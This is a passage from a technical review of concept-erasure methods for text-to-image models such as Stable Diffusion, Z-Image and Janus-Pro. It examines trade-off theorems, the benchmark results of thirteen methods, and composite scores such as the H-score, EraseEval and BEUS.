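For "horse", $\kappa=0.81$ and the estimate of $L$ from the base model is 0.174. If the target probability must be at most 0.05, every activation in the horse region must move by at least $0.95/0.174$, or 5.5 units, and the average non-target activation by at least 4.4 units. For "castle", the minimum movement of the average non-target activation is only 1.5 units.

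The bound also gives the lowest possible $\varepsilon$ for a given displacement. If a developer accepts an average displacement of 2, the minimum for "horse" is $1-0.174\times2/0.81$, or 0.57, so no method could keep horses below 57 per cent on every prompt. For "castle" the same formula gives a negative number, so the bound does not limit erasure at that displacement. Whenever $\kappa$ is above zero, no method can achieve both perfect erasure and zero displacement.

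### Thirteen methods on five targets

Wang and colleagues erased each of the five targets from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and generated around 200 images for each kind of prompt. To write indirect prompts, they collected words that often accompany the target in web captions, such as "saddle" and "polo" for "horse" or "moat" and "drawbridge" for "castle", and left out the target's name. Four percentages, all from their 65-label CLIP classifier, summarise the results:

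- Unlearning accuracy (UA) is the share of images from direct prompts that the classifier does not label as the target.
- The indirect recovery rate (IRR) is the share of images from indirect prompts that it does label as the target, so lower is better.
- Neighbour preservation (NP) divides the recognition rate for each neighbour concept after erasure by the base model's rate, then averages over the neighbours.
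- Control preservation (CP) is the same calculation for unrelated concepts.

The table gives averages over the five targets for eight of the methods. SEOT, the only new name, adjusts the text embedding during generation.

| Method | UA | IRR | NP | CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.0 | 58.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| UCE | 80.6 | 10.5 | 88.6 | 99.3 |
| SEOT | 82.6 | 24.5 | 85.1 | 98.7 |
| ESD | 80.7 | 20.9 | 80.6 | 97.0 |
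| AdvUnlearn | 98.5 | 9.0 | 71.5 | 99.4 |
| SAFREE | 91.4 | 8.4 | 64.7 | 85.7 |
| SLD | 99.6 | 0.5 | 58.8 | 89.1 |
| RECE | 99.4 | 3.0 | 56.1 | 93.5 |
| STEREO | 99.8 | 3.5 | 18.0 | 70.8 |

(STEREO's results for the separate targets average 98.5 for UA, so the published 99.8 looks like a slip, though it doesn't affect the comparison.)

No method averages both above 90 for UA and above 80 for NP. Two methods that try to protect other concepts come closest. TRUST, which fine-tunes only the neurons most associated with the target, reaches a UA of 94.2 and an NP of 76.4. CPE, which trains small gates and penalises changes to other concepts, reaches a UA of 99.6 and an NP of 71.9. These thresholds are round numbers, and TRUST would pass if the NP threshold were 75. But nearly every method preserves unrelated concepts far better than neighbours.

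STEREO's losses are weak evidence of how much locality robust erasure must sacrifice. With SLD, the target reappears less often on indirect prompts and more than three times as much of the neighbours is kept, so most of STEREO's damage must come from how STEREO works. The experiment suggests that the best current methods lose about a quarter to two-fifths of their neighbour images when they almost completely remove the target. That loss is substantial, but no survey of existing methods can show that a better one is impossible.

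The base model's IRR averages only 58.7 per cent, ranging from 9.5 for "castle" to 96.0 for "cat", so SEOT's 24.5 is about two-fifths of the original rate. For "dog", SEOT did not reduce leakage (27.0 per cent before erasure and 30.0 after).

Some methods pass both limits on individual targets. SEOT on "castle" has a UA of 98.0 and an NP of 98.2, but its IRR of 6.5 is not far below the base model's 9.5, so it left most of the indirect routes open. AdvUnlearn on "castle" is a more convincing exception to the trade-off, with a UA of 100, an IRR of 1.0 and an NP of 83.1. Showing that a method escapes the trade-off requires the indirect rate as well, because UA covers only direct prompts and the theorem concerns all prompts.

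### Whether the damage follows the overlap

The theorem predicts more damage where $\kappa$ is larger. STEREO's results match this ordering exactly, with NP falling from 31.96 for "castle" to 1.81 for "dog". AdvUnlearn's results follow the same order, but ESD's do not.

The neighbour lists suggest another explanation, however. All five neighbours of "dog" are dogs. Four of the seven for "horse" are horses (pony, mare, stallion and foal), while donkey, zebra and mule are different animals. The third column below counts the neighbours that are examples of the concept itself, treating pandas and cubs as bears and a keep as a castle.

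| Target | Estimated $\kappa$ | Neighbours that are kinds of the target | NP, STEREO | NP, AdvUnlearn | NP, ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| castle | 0.27 | 1 of 6 | 32.0 | 83.1 | 83.0 |
| cat | 0.77 | 1 of 5 | 27.6 | 72.4 | 87.4 |
| horse | 0.81 | 4 of 7 | 14.7 | 71.4 | 81.1 |
| bear | 0.82 | 4 of 5 | 13.8 | 67.4 | 58.0 |
| dog | 0.89 | 5 of 5 | 1.8 | 63.1 | 93.5 |

A perfect method that removed every kind of the target and left everything else unchanged would have an NP of 83 for "castle", 80 for "cat", 43 for "horse", 20 for "bear" and 0 for "dog". STEREO's scores follow the same order, yet the perfect method would damage nothing the developer wanted to keep. ESD's NP of 93.5 for "dog", which Wang and colleagues describe as good preservation, means that the erased model still drew labradors and beagles.

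Overlap and kinship are hard to separate here because the estimate of $\kappa$ depends on the same lists. For "horse", the mare prompts alone cover 0.78 of the target's activations, compared with 0.41 for donkey and 0.30 for zebra. Five further targets, "snake", "fish", "tree", "butterfly" and "car", help a little. Nearly all their neighbours are kinds of the target, so kinship hardly varies while the estimated $\kappa$ rises from 0.37 to 0.83. Across that range, the average NP of four methods falls only from 65.0 to 58.8. This fall is consistent with the theorem, but kinship could explain most of the steep decline in the first experiment.

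"Cat" is the best test of real collateral damage, since most people do not mean lynxes, leopards, tigers or cheetahs when they say "cat". AdvUnlearn erased cats completely, with a UA of 100 and an IRR of 0, and its NP was 72.4. Losing every kitten would account for 20 of the missing 28 points, and damage to lynxes and big cats would account for the rest. If some kittens survived, the damage to the other animals was larger. Determining how much larger would require a separate score for each neighbour, because the published results are averages.

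Wang and colleagues also measured displacement directly. STEREO moved neighbour activations by 75.9 units for "castle" and by 233 to 257 for the four animals. When they solved the bound for $L$, they got nearly the same value for all five targets (a spread of 7.8 per cent) and took this as a sign that STEREO operates close to the theoretical limit. But they used displacements from one layer and $\kappa$ from another. At the layer where they measured the displacements, the estimated $\kappa$ is 0.39 for "castle" and 0.36 for "cat". With these values, the implied $L$ varies more than threefold, from 0.0015 for "cat" to 0.0050 for "castle", so the near-constant result depends on combining the two layers.

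Evidence from newer generators is thin. On SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion 1.4, only ESD was tested, on three targets. Its NP was 90.9 for "cat", 85.0 for "castle" and 77.1 for "dog", again falling as the estimated $\kappa$ rose (0.65, 0.72 and 0.92). ESD's UA was 99 for "cat" and 91 for "castle", so it passed both limits on two of the three targets. No indirect rates were published, so it is unknown whether those erasures were robust.

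On FLUX, which processes text and image together, ESD did much worse. Its NP was between 35.6 and 40.5 while unrelated concepts stayed above 95, and its UA was no higher than 85. These results confirm that erasure damages neighbouring concepts most, but they don't test the role of $\kappa$, because the substitute measure for FLUX was near 1 even for an aeroplane and a teapot. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the predicted scaling is untested on this kind of model. They also studied only objects, so the results may not apply to artists' styles, faces or nudity.

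### What the proof assumes about neighbours

The minimum-displacement assumption, as stated, covers only prompts whose images showed the target. If a donkey prompt never produced a horse, an erasure method has nothing to remove, and the assumption does not require the prompt's activation to move. The second step of the proof, however, does require it to move. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues extend the assumption to every activation within $\rho$ of the target's region "by continuity of the displacement field".

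Continuity does not guarantee that a displacement at one prompt also disturbs prompts a distance $\rho$ away. The displacement could be 5.5 at a horse prompt and shrink smoothly to zero at a donkey prompt that far away. The proof therefore assumes the disturbance it is meant to derive for neighbour prompts that never showed the target. The theorem also puts no upper limit on $\rho$. With a large enough radius, every concept overlaps with every other, so the minimum disturbance from erasing "castle" would be the same as from erasing "dog".

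Without the extension, it follows only that outputs must change for prompts that did produce the target, including "a mare" and any donkey prompt that sometimes yields a horse. The developer asked for those changes.

The intuition about horses and donkeys is still partly sound. An edit that moves horse prompts a long way but leaves nearby donkey prompts alone has to change abruptly somewhere between them, and an attacker can search the unedited side of that boundary for prompts that still produce horses. This is a good reason to expect robust methods to damage close neighbours in practice, though it doesn't establish a minimum amount of damage.

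The coefficient $\kappa$ is the share of the target's region that overlaps with other concepts. The average displacement depends on $q$, the share of non-target prompts whose activations fall in that overlap. In Appendix G, Wang and colleagues further assume that $q$ is at least $\kappa$, which they call mass-volume regularity, on the grounds that prompts sample each region roughly evenly. But sampling evenly doesn't make the two shares equal, because the other concepts' regions can be far larger than the target's.

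In their own vocabulary, $q$ can be far smaller than $\kappa$. The vocabulary has 64 concepts besides "horse", all with equal weight, and seven of them are neighbours. If only neighbours' prompts can fall in the overlap, $q$ is at most $7/64$, or 0.11, while $\kappa$ is 0.81. Replacing $\kappa$ with $q$ lowers the minimum average displacement in the worked example from 4.4 to 0.6.

A rough check against STEREO's measurements also suggests that the published bound is too high. In a test with "horse" as the target, STEREO moved neighbours by about 9.0 units and unrelated concepts by 2.1. If the seven neighbours moved by the first amount and the other 57 concepts by the second, the average would be 2.9. With STEREO's IRR for "horse" (7.5 per cent) as a substitute for $\varepsilon$, the bound requires 4.3. The check is inconclusive because many of the 57 are animals that probably moved further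 than the unrelated concepts did, and STEREO's worst prompt may leak much more than its average one.

The first step of the proof also has a smaller error. It assumes that every prompt in the target's region produces the target with probability 1, but a prompt is included if an image generated from it shows the target. A prompt that yields a horse one time in five can therefore be included, and its probability needs to fall by only $0.2-\varepsilon$. Many indirect prompts are probably like this, so their activations could move much less than $(1-\varepsilon)/L$.

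### Moving an activation is not the same as spoiling an image

Even if the bound held exactly, it would limit displacement, whereas the locality criterion concerns what appears in the pictures. The smoothness assumption guarantees that a small displacement causes only a small change in probability, but a large displacement may still change nothing that a user would notice. The activation might move in a direction that alters the lighting or the pose, or later layers might compensate.

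Across methods, the distance a neighbour's activations move is a poor guide to whether the neighbour is preserved. For "castle", ESD moved the neighbours' activations by 128.4 units and kept an NP of 83.0, while STEREO moved them by only 75.9 units and had an NP of 32.0. For "dog", the two methods moved the neighbours' activations by similar amounts, 235.4 units for ESD and 257.0 for STEREO, but ESD kept 93.5 per cent of neighbour recognition and STEREO kept 1.8 per cent.

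SEOT raises the opposite difficulty. Wang and colleagues report that SEOT's change to the text embedding caused no measurable displacement at the layer they used, although it removed the target from 82.6 per cent of direct-prompt images. Under the smoothness assumption, such a large fall in probability requires a displacement. Either the measurement missed SEOT's effect or the assumption fails at that layer.

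### A trade-off theorem based on information

Fu and colleagues also state a trade-off. It involves the mutual information $I(C;X)$, which is zero when images do not reveal whether the prompt contained the target, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{fid}}$, the average FID between the erased and base models on prompts without the target. They claim that for any erasure method

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fid}}+\alpha\,I(C;X)\ge\beta$$

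for some positive constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If so, removing all the information would always damage other images.

The only argument for the trade-off is a sketch, which assumes that erasure must update weights that other prompts also use. Some methods don't change the weights at all. For example, a service could replace each prompt containing the target with a random prompt that doesn't contain it, and pass all other prompts unchanged to the original model. Images would no longer depend on whether the original prompt contained the target, so the mutual information would be zero. Prompts without the target would give the same images as before, so the fidelity loss would also be zero. The sum would therefore be zero, which is less than any positive $\beta$.

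In a related theorem, the minimum fidelity loss grows with a concept's entanglement, but the rate of growth and the constants are unspecified, and the proof is again only a sketch. The bound on residual information is wrong. It is $\log\left(1/(1-2e)\right)$, where $e$ is the error rate of the best possible classifier that guesses from an image whether the prompt contained the target. The bound is zero when the classifier is perfect ($e=0$), which is possible only if all the information remains in the images. It is infinite when the classifier is at chance level ($e=1/2$) and no information remains.

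The experiments do not show the claimed trade-off either. When Fu and colleagues removed the training term that protects other images, FID worsened from 14.3 to 20.4, and the target's detection rate also rose slightly, from 0.4 to 0.6 per cent, so protecting other images had not weakened erasure. These theorems add no reliable support to Wang and colleagues' argument.

### Acting only when the target is present

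The prompt-swapping counterexample suggests a general way to avoid both theorems by intervening only when the target is present. Such a method can move horse prompts as far as necessary and leave donkey prompts where they were. Its displacement jumps at the boundary, so the argument from continuity fails. An ordinary filter on finished images can block horses without moving any activations at all. Wang and colleagues say their result covers methods that act during generation, but only if those methods satisfy the same assumptions.

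The trade-off then depends on the detector's mistakes. Suppose a prompt detector scores "a jockey at the racetrack" 0.55 for the presence of a horse and "a donkey in a field" 0.60. Any threshold low enough to flag the jockey prompt also flags the donkey prompt. Robustness and locality conflict again, but a better detector can reduce the conflict without changing how the generator represents animals. A detector that takes the image as input may separate the two easily, because only the jockey's picture contains a horse.

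Semantic Surgery is a method of this type, and Xiong and colleagues claim that it achieves high completeness and robustness with little loss of locality. Its results on paraphrases give the claim limited support, but it was not among the 13 methods, and its tests were not a demanding check of the trade-off. The object tests covered ten classes, which include a few similar pairs, such as automobile and truck, but none like cat and lynx. The paraphrases described the target, whereas Wang and colleagues' indirect prompts mention only its surroundings. When Xiong and colleagues checked that prompts with and without a target give different similarity scores, the prompts without it named unrelated objects. This made the check easier, because a lamp is easier to tell from a chair than a stool is.

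The most similar of the 13 is SAFREE, which also adapts to each prompt's embedding. Wang and colleagues gave it 12 terms to suppress for each target, including synonyms and breeds, so at least for "dog", part of its low NP of 64.7 comes from suppressing terms on that list. The score therefore doesn't clearly show that adaptation is not enough.

*To Erase, or Not to Erase* proposes another way to avoid the trade-off. Its method, PARSE, represents the target and the concepts to keep as directions in the cross-attention values. It subtracts from the target's directions anything they share with the others, then erases what is left. The concepts to keep then pass through that layer unchanged, but so does whatever the target shares with them. If the value vector for "horse" is $(3,4)$ and the first coordinate is the part it shares with "donkey", PARSE removes the 4 and keeps the 3. Experiments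 would have to test whether the remaining 3 is enough to generate a horse from an indirect prompt.

The paper reports robust erasure without a loss of utility, but its combined score measures utility by FID, which can stay almost the same when a single neighbouring concept disappears. As written, the method's list of concepts to keep is the entire remaining vocabulary. Tens of thousands of token vectors would probably span the whole space of values and leave no direction to erase. The working version therefore presumably uses a shorter list, and any neighbour missing from that list is not protected.

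A direct test would run Semantic Surgery and PARSE on the prompts that Wang and colleagues used for "horse" and "cat". The evaluator would count ponies, mares, stallions, foals and kittens as part of the target instead of as neighbours, and report the IRR alongside the survival rate of each remaining neighbour. A method that kept horses out of the racetrack pictures and still drew donkeys, zebras and mules would show that the trade-off is a weakness of current methods. If every method failed, the claim that the trade-off is a structural limit would be more credible but still unproven.

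## Combining the criteria into one verdict

A developer choosing an erasure method has at least three scores for each candidate, and the scores rarely rank the candidates in the same order. In the CIFAR-10 test that Xiong and colleagues reran, MACE removes the target most completely on simple prompts and Semantic Surgery resists paraphrases best, but neither preserves the other classes as well as the unmodified base model. Researchers can combine the criteria in four ways: by taking a harmonic mean, subtracting one score from another, setting limits that every score must meet, or making a Pareto comparison, in which one method beats another only if it is no worse on every criterion and better on at least one.

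### The harmonic mean

For this test, Xiong and colleagues combine $\text{Acc}_E$ and $\text{Acc}_R$ (target detection on simple and paraphrased prompts) with $\text{Acc}_L$ (recognition of the other classes) in an H-score. It subtracts the first two from 100, so that higher is always better, and takes the harmonic mean:

$$H=\frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{100-\text{Acc}_E}+\dfrac{1}{100-\text{Acc}_R}+\dfrac{1}{\text{Acc}_L}}$$

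Receler's averages are 2.5, 10.0 and 81.58, which give

$$H=\frac{3}{\frac{1}{97.5}+\frac{1}{90.0}+\frac{1}{81.58}}\approx 89.2$$

The published score is 88.74, because Xiong and colleagues calculate H for each of the ten classes and then average the results. Uneven scores pull a harmonic mean down, so this method never gives a higher result than calculating H once from the class averages. The difference is largest for AC, which would score 73.0 from the averages but has a published score of 70.00, mainly because it scored only 38.97 on "bird". This 3-point difference is larger than Receler's lead over MACE, so a paper should state whether it averaged before or after calculating H.

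The harmonic mean, H, gives useless models low scores. The base model would score 0.9, 12.8 and 87.33 on the three terms, for an ordinary average of 33.7 but an H of 2.5. A model that returns a grey image for every prompt would have an ordinary average of 66.7 but an H of zero.

The combined score is less good at comparing reasonable models. Because the base model's $\text{Acc}_L$ is 87.33, a perfect erasure that harmed nothing would score 95.4 instead of 100. Dividing $\text{Acc}_L$ by the base model's figure would fix this. Two of the three terms also measure removal, so locality gets only a third of the weight, which suits only some applications.

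H also sets no minimum standard for safety. Suppose one model never draws nudity on simple prompts but draws it for 10 per cent of paraphrases, and preserves all other concepts perfectly. Its H is 96.4. Another model never draws nudity at all but recognisably draws only 85 per cent of other concepts, for an H of 94.4. A developer who needs to keep nudity out would choose the second model, even though its score is lower.

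Rankings by harmonic mean do not carry over between tasks either. Xiong and colleagues score celebrity erasure with a two-term harmonic mean of removal and preservation. After erasing 100 celebrities, Semantic Surgery scored about 0.965, MACE 0.892, UCE 0.554 and Receler 0.441, although Receler had the second-best harmonic mean for single objects.

### A difference under the name of a harmonic score

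For artistic styles, Xiong and colleagues report a score called $H_a$, or "harmonic balance". Despite the name, it is a subtraction:

$$H_a=\text{CLIP}_s-\text{CLIP}_e$$

Here $\text{CLIP}_e$ is the average similarity between prompt and image for 100 erased artists, and $\text{CLIP}_s$ is the same average for 100 artists whose styles the model should keep.

| Method | Erased artists | Retained artists | $H_a$ |
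|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 29.63 | 28.90 | −0.73 |
| AC | 29.26 | 28.54 | −0.72 |
| ESD-u | 19.66 | 19.55 | −0.11 |
| Receler | 23.25 | 23.17 | −0.08 |
| UCE | 21.35 | 26.32 | 4.97 |
| MACE | 22.59 | 28.58 | 5.99 |
| Semantic Surgery | 20.75 | 28.84 | 8.09 |

(The paper leaves the base model's $H_a$ blank, so the −0.73 is a calculation from its other two figures.)

MACE lowered the erased artists' score by 7.04 points and the retained artists' score by only 0.32, and its $H_a$ reflects this. ESD-u lowered the two scores by 9.97 and 9.35 points, so it damaged the styles it was supposed to keep almost as much as those it was supposed to remove. Yet its $H_a$ is higher than those of AC and the base model, which damaged almost nothing. Because $H_a$ is a difference, a model that scores high on both groups can get the same value as one that scores low on both. The grey-image model would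 score about zero, ahead of the four models listed at the top of the table.

$H_a$ also depends on how the two groups compared before erasure. *Z-Erase* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used the same formula on a newer generator, Z-Image Turbo. When its method erased objects such as a church, the erased concepts' score fell only from 24.7 to 23.1, but $H_a$ was 7.4, the second-highest value for that category. The retained concepts must therefore have scored 30.5 after erasure. Unless erasure raised their score, the unmodified model's $H_a$ was already at least 5.8, so the method added at most 1.6 points.

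The same paper shows why readers need the two original scores as well as the difference between them. In its celebrity test, EraseAnything, a method designed for the generator FLUX, scored 27.36 on retained people and 23.25 on erased ones. The difference is 4.11, but the table lists it as 3.71, which wrongly places EraseAnything below UCE's 3.79.

### Pass-or-fail limits

The formal definitions of completeness and locality set limits rather than produce a score. Suppose a developer requires the target to appear in at most 5 per cent of images, for both simple and paraphrased prompts, and allows average recognition of the other classes to fall by at most 5 points. That average is 87.33 for the base model, so a method needs an $\text{Acc}_L$ of at least 82.33.

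Semantic Surgery, with an $\text{Acc}_L$ of 85.56, is the only method that passes on average. UCE has almost the same $\text{Acc}_L$ (85.50) but leaves the target in 28.2 per cent of paraphrased images. Receler (81.58) and MACE (79.09) fail on both paraphrases and locality. If the developer relaxes the limits to 15 per cent and 10 points, Receler and MACE also pass.

The averages also hide failures on particular targets. The last two columns of the next table give each method's worst result among airplane, automobile, bird and cat, the four classes that the main table in Xiong and colleagues' paper reports separately.

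| Method | H | Target on paraphrases, average (%) | Fall in $\text{Acc}_L$, average (points) | Target on paraphrases, worst of four (%) | Fall in $\text{Acc}_L$, worst of four (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Surgery | 93.58 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 4 | 7.8 |
| Receler | 88.74 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 26 | 7.3 |
| MACE | 87.13 | 13.8 | 8.2 | 24 | 12.7 |
| UCE | 81.90 | 28.2 | 1.8 | 62 | 2.4 |
| ESD-u | 73.72 | 39.4 | 5.5 | 64 | 9.6 |
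| AC | 70.00 | 47.6 | 1.8 | 82 | 3.8 |

(For "bird", the calculation uses 87.56 as the base model's $\text{Acc}_L$, to correct for the paper's apparently misordered figures.)

Under the strict limits, Semantic Surgery fails on automobile, where $\text{Acc}_L$ fell from 87.56 to 79.78. Under the looser limits, Semantic Surgery passes on all four classes, but Receler fails on automobile and bird, and MACE fails on automobile, bird and cat. The limits therefore have to apply to each target separately.

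Sampling error makes some of these verdicts uncertain. The figures for $\text{Acc}_L$ are consistent with 450 images per erased class, which would give the 7.78-point loss for "automobile" a margin of error of about 5 points, so the true loss could be within the tolerance. The passes are no more certain. If each class had 50 paraphrased images, the 4 per cent for "automobile" represents two images, and the true rate could be as high as 12 per cent. An evaluator therefore needs a third verdict, "undecided", for results compatible with both passing and failing.

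Limits are still the closest of the four approaches to what a developer needs to know, provided the developer bases them on the harm a failure would cause and sets them before seeing any results. A researcher who sets them afterwards can usually find a pair of limits that favours a preferred method. Researchers can reduce this problem by publishing the tightest limits each method meets on each target, so that readers can apply their own.

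### Pareto comparison

A Pareto comparison does not need weights or limits. On the CIFAR-10 averages, Semantic Surgery is better than UCE, Receler, AC and both versions of ESD on all three measures, so it ranks above them however a developer weights the measures. It does not beat MACE on all three, because MACE left the target in 0.4 per cent of images from simple prompts, compared with 1.5 per cent for Semantic Surgery.

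Some of these wins are very narrow. Semantic Surgery's lead over AC in locality is 0.03 points, or about one image in 4,500. If two more images had gone in AC's favor, AC would have counted as unbeaten, even though the target still appeared in nearly half of the images generated from paraphrased prompts. A sensible comparison therefore ignores differences that chance could explain.

More seriously, a Pareto comparison cannot reject a useless model that is best on one criterion. No erasure method matched the base model's $\text{Acc}_L$ of 87.33, so the base model is also unbeaten, even though it erases nothing. In the style test, ESD-u is unbeaten because it has the lowest score on erased artists. Extra criteria tend to make this worse by giving each method another chance to come first. Among the 13 methods that Wang and colleagues tested, for example, UCE preserves neighbours better than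 SLD but removes the target less well, so neither beats the other. Applying minimum limits first and comparing only the methods that pass would avoid the problem.

Jiang and colleagues build a related idea into training. At each step, their method reduces the erasure loss as much as it can without letting the preservation loss rise by more than a small tolerance. They prove that training converges to a Pareto stationary point, where no small change to the weights would improve both losses at once. But the unmodified model is already such a point, because its preservation loss is zero and can't be lowered. Convergence therefore doesn't show that the target has gone, which can only be established by measurements on images.

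### EraseEval

In *Erasing with Precision*, Fuchi and Takagi (2025) proposed EraseEval, which multiplies four scores so that a failure on any of them lowers the overall score. They tested 11 methods on 18 concepts with Stable Diffusion 1.4. In the formulas, $f$ is the base model, $f_C$ is the model after erasure of concept $C$, and $p$ is a prompt.

- **$M_1$, response to direct prompts.** A multimodal language model captions the images from both models, and $M_1$ is the cosine similarity of the two captions. It becomes zero if the captioning model and a separate detector both find the target in the erased model's image.
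- **$M_2$, response to implicit prompts.** A language model writes prompts that avoid the target's name, and the evaluator keeps those that make the base model draw the target. $M_2$ is the cosine similarity of the two models' images, with the same rule for zero.
- **$M_3$, fit to ordinary captions.** This is the erased model's CLIP score divided by the base model's, capped at 1.
- **$M_4$, image quality.** This uses CMMD, where lower is better:

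$$M_4=\max\left(0,\ \min\left(1,\ 2-\frac{\text{CMMD}(f_C(p))}{\text{CMMD}(f(p))}\right)\right)$$

$M_4$ therefore reaches zero when CMMD doubles. The final score is the geometric mean:

$$M=\sqrt[4]{M_1M_2M_3M_4}$$

An unmodified model, which draws the target on request, scores zero, and so does a model that returns only grey images. The table gives the four parts for objects, followed by the final score in each category.

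| Method | $M_1$ | $M_2$ | $M_3$ | $M_4$ | Objects | Styles | Copyrighted content | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receler | 0.957 | 0.659 | 0.964 | 0.974 | 0.877 | 0.790 | 0.869 | 0.856 |
| UCE | 0.835 | 0.579 | 0.993 | 0.999 | 0.832 | 0.749 | 0.881 | 0.859 |
| MACE | 0.624 | 0.473 | 0.995 | 0.987 | 0.734 | 0.721 | 0.897 | 0.868 |
| FMN | 0.579 | 0.495 | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.729 | 0.654 | 0.896 | 0.904 |
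| ESD | 0.485 | 0.302 | 0.991 | 0.998 | 0.617 | 0.641 | 0.815 | 0.852 |
| SDD | 0.937 | 0.561 | 0.365 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Multiplying the criterion scores works as intended for SDD (Safe Distillation Diffusion), a fine-tuning method. SDD removed objects very well but damaged ordinary images so much that its final score is zero.

A score that is low but not zero has much less effect. FMN had an $M_2$ of only 0.190 on styles, but its other three component scores were all above 0.97 and its final score was 0.654. The harmonic mean of the same four numbers is 0.48. The fourth root makes failures look milder, so a reader who saw only 0.654 would not suspect how badly FMN handled implicit prompts.

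A low $M_2$ is also ambiguous. By design, the base model's images for these prompts contain the target, so removing a painter's style lowers similarity to the original image even when the erasure is perfect. Fuchi and Takagi interpret the low scores on styles as evidence that rephrasing brings the style back. They are probably right, because SDD changes pictures drastically and should have scored lowest if such changes were the main cause of low scores, yet it has the highest $M_2$ on styles (0.578). Reporting separately how often the target reappeared would remove the doubt.

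EraseEval measures locality only with $M_3$ and $M_4$, which use 1,000 everyday captions from MS-COCO. Both are close to 1 for nearly every method. Fuchi and Takagi conclude that these measures do not separate the methods, and also that all the methods except SDD have minimal impact on other concepts. The scores support only the first conclusion. Receler leads on objects and styles in EraseEval, but on EraseBench it reduced recognition of similar artists by 46 points. A score that combines EraseEval's measures can miss this kind of damage because $M_3$ and $M_4$ test only everyday captions.

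### BEUS

BEUS (Balanced Erasure Utility Score), which *To Erase, or Not to Erase* introduced in July 2026, combines attack success with image quality. Both measures are better when lower, so the first step converts them to scores between 0 and 1:

$$\text{ASR}_{sc}=1-\frac{\text{ASR}}{100},\qquad \text{FID}_{sc}=\frac{1}{1+\log(1+\text{FID})}$$

BEUS is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{BEUS}=\frac{2\,\text{ASR}_{sc}\,\text{FID}_{sc}}{\text{ASR}_{sc}+\text{FID}_{sc}}$$

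The paper plots BEUS as bubble areas on a chart, but readers can calculate it from the published attack rates and FID. The table gives the results for nudity, calculated with natural logarithms and five attacks: one that learns an embedding, two that search for adversarial prompts, and the prompts from SEE and EraseBench.

| Model | Average ASR (%) | Highest ASR (%) | FID | BEUS from average ASR | BEUS from highest ASR |
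|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 83.1 | 89.9 | 14.23 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| ESD | 49.7 | 86.1 | 14.95 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| AdvUnlearn | 19.8 | 67.7 | 15.82 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| STEREO | 5.6 | 7.3 | 16.71 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| PARSE | 5.0 | 6.9 | 14.24 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

PARSE, the paper's own method, comes first in both columns. But averaging over attacks, as the paper does, makes AdvUnlearn look almost as good, even though a learned embedding brings nudity back in 67.7 per cent of attempts against it. The last column is therefore the better guide to security.

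Another problem with the scale is that an untouched model's FID of 14.23 gives a utility score of only 0.27. A method that stopped every attack and left ordinary images unchanged would therefore have a BEUS of 0.42, although the formula's nominal maximum is 1. The logarithm also understates severe damage. At an FID of 77.72, which UCE reached after erasing 100 artists, a method that stopped every attack would still have a BEUS of 0.31. A model with undamaged images would get the same score if 62 per cent of attacks succeeded, though few developers would consider the two models equally good.

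The paper's supplement gives no formula but describes a different calculation, in which the utility half also includes the CLIP score and two other image measures. The paper's written verdicts also do not always match its numbers. The main text calls Semantic Surgery "mostly vulnerable to adversarial attacks", but the supplement lists attack success rates of 2.94 to 6.48 per cent for nudity under the three adversarial attacks. Anyone who uses BEUS should also publish the attack rates and the image measures.

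### Whether verdicts carry over to newer generators

Nearly all of these results come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. The criteria apply to any generator because they concern only prompts and images. But most erasure methods edit particular parts of a model that newer generators may not have.

Z-Image is a single-stream diffusion transformer. It has no separate cross-attention layers, so it places the tokens of the prompt and the image in one sequence and uses the same weight matrices for both. Jiang and colleagues found that fine-tuning those matrices to suppress a word also disrupted the drawing process, and the model produced noise. They solved this by restricting the changes to the text tokens:

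$$H'=HW+S_TH\,\Delta W$$

In this formula, $H$ holds the tokens, $W$ is the original matrix, $\Delta W$ is the learned change, and $S_T$ sets the change to zero for image tokens. With this adjustment, older fine-tuning methods ran on Z-Image without collapsing.

Their ranking changed, however. Jiang and colleagues used the same I2P nudity test and NudeNet cut-off as Xiong and colleagues. The table gives the number of detections and, in brackets, the share of the base model's detections that remained.

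| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Z-Image Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 751 | 649 |
| ESD-u | 55 (7%) | 362 (56%) |
| MACE | 123 (16%) | 199 (31%) |
| UCE | 165 (22%) | 157 (24%) |
| AC | 215 (29%) | 333 (51%) |
| ESD-x | 410 (55%) | 381 (59%) |

(The Z-Image figure for AC is the better of two versions.)

ESD-u falls from first place to fourth. UCE removes about the same share of nudity from both models, but its side effects are much worse on Z-Image. On everyday captions, it lowers the CLIP score from 31.34 to 30.85 on Stable Diffusion and from 31.47 to 21.66 on Z-Image. A developer who chose either method based on the older results would have been badly misled. Part of the change may come from how Jiang and colleagues adapted and tuned their competitors' methods, so the new figures don't settle how well those methods work either.

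The paper's own method left 161 detections and kept the CLIP score at 31.25, a clear improvement in the balance between completeness and locality. Its robustness is modest, since the strongest attack still produced nudity on 42.81 per cent of 285 adversarial prompts. A simpler method, which blocks attention to the target word, failed when a user misspelled "Eiffel" as "Eiffle".

Autoregressive generators differ even more from Stable Diffusion. Janus-Pro uses a language model to predict an image patch by patch, each based on the patches before it. When Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied ESD directly to Janus-Pro in *EAR*, the images deteriorated, and erasing "nudity" had no effect on prompts containing "naked".

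Fan and colleagues' own method, EAR, adds up the training loss over groups of neighbouring patches and ignores groups where the loss is small. They report an average removal rate of 79 per cent. If this is the fall in the number of images showing the target, about a fifth of those images remain, which is much weaker than the best results on Stable Diffusion. They also built a benchmark by asking several language models for pairs of prompts with and without the target, then discarding pairs whose images did not match the prompts. This filtering ensures that the base model can draw the target. But the same procedure supplies EAR's training data, so a good result for EAR on the benchmark is weak evidence that it works on prompts from other sources.

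Infinity, another autoregressive generator, draws a coarse version of the whole image and then adds detail at successively finer scales. In *SACE*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report that erasure methods designed for diffusion models wreck Infinity's images when applied at every scale. They attribute this to erasure flattening the model's predictions, so that it picks image tokens almost at random. UCE and FMN worked to some degree when applied only at the coarsest scale.

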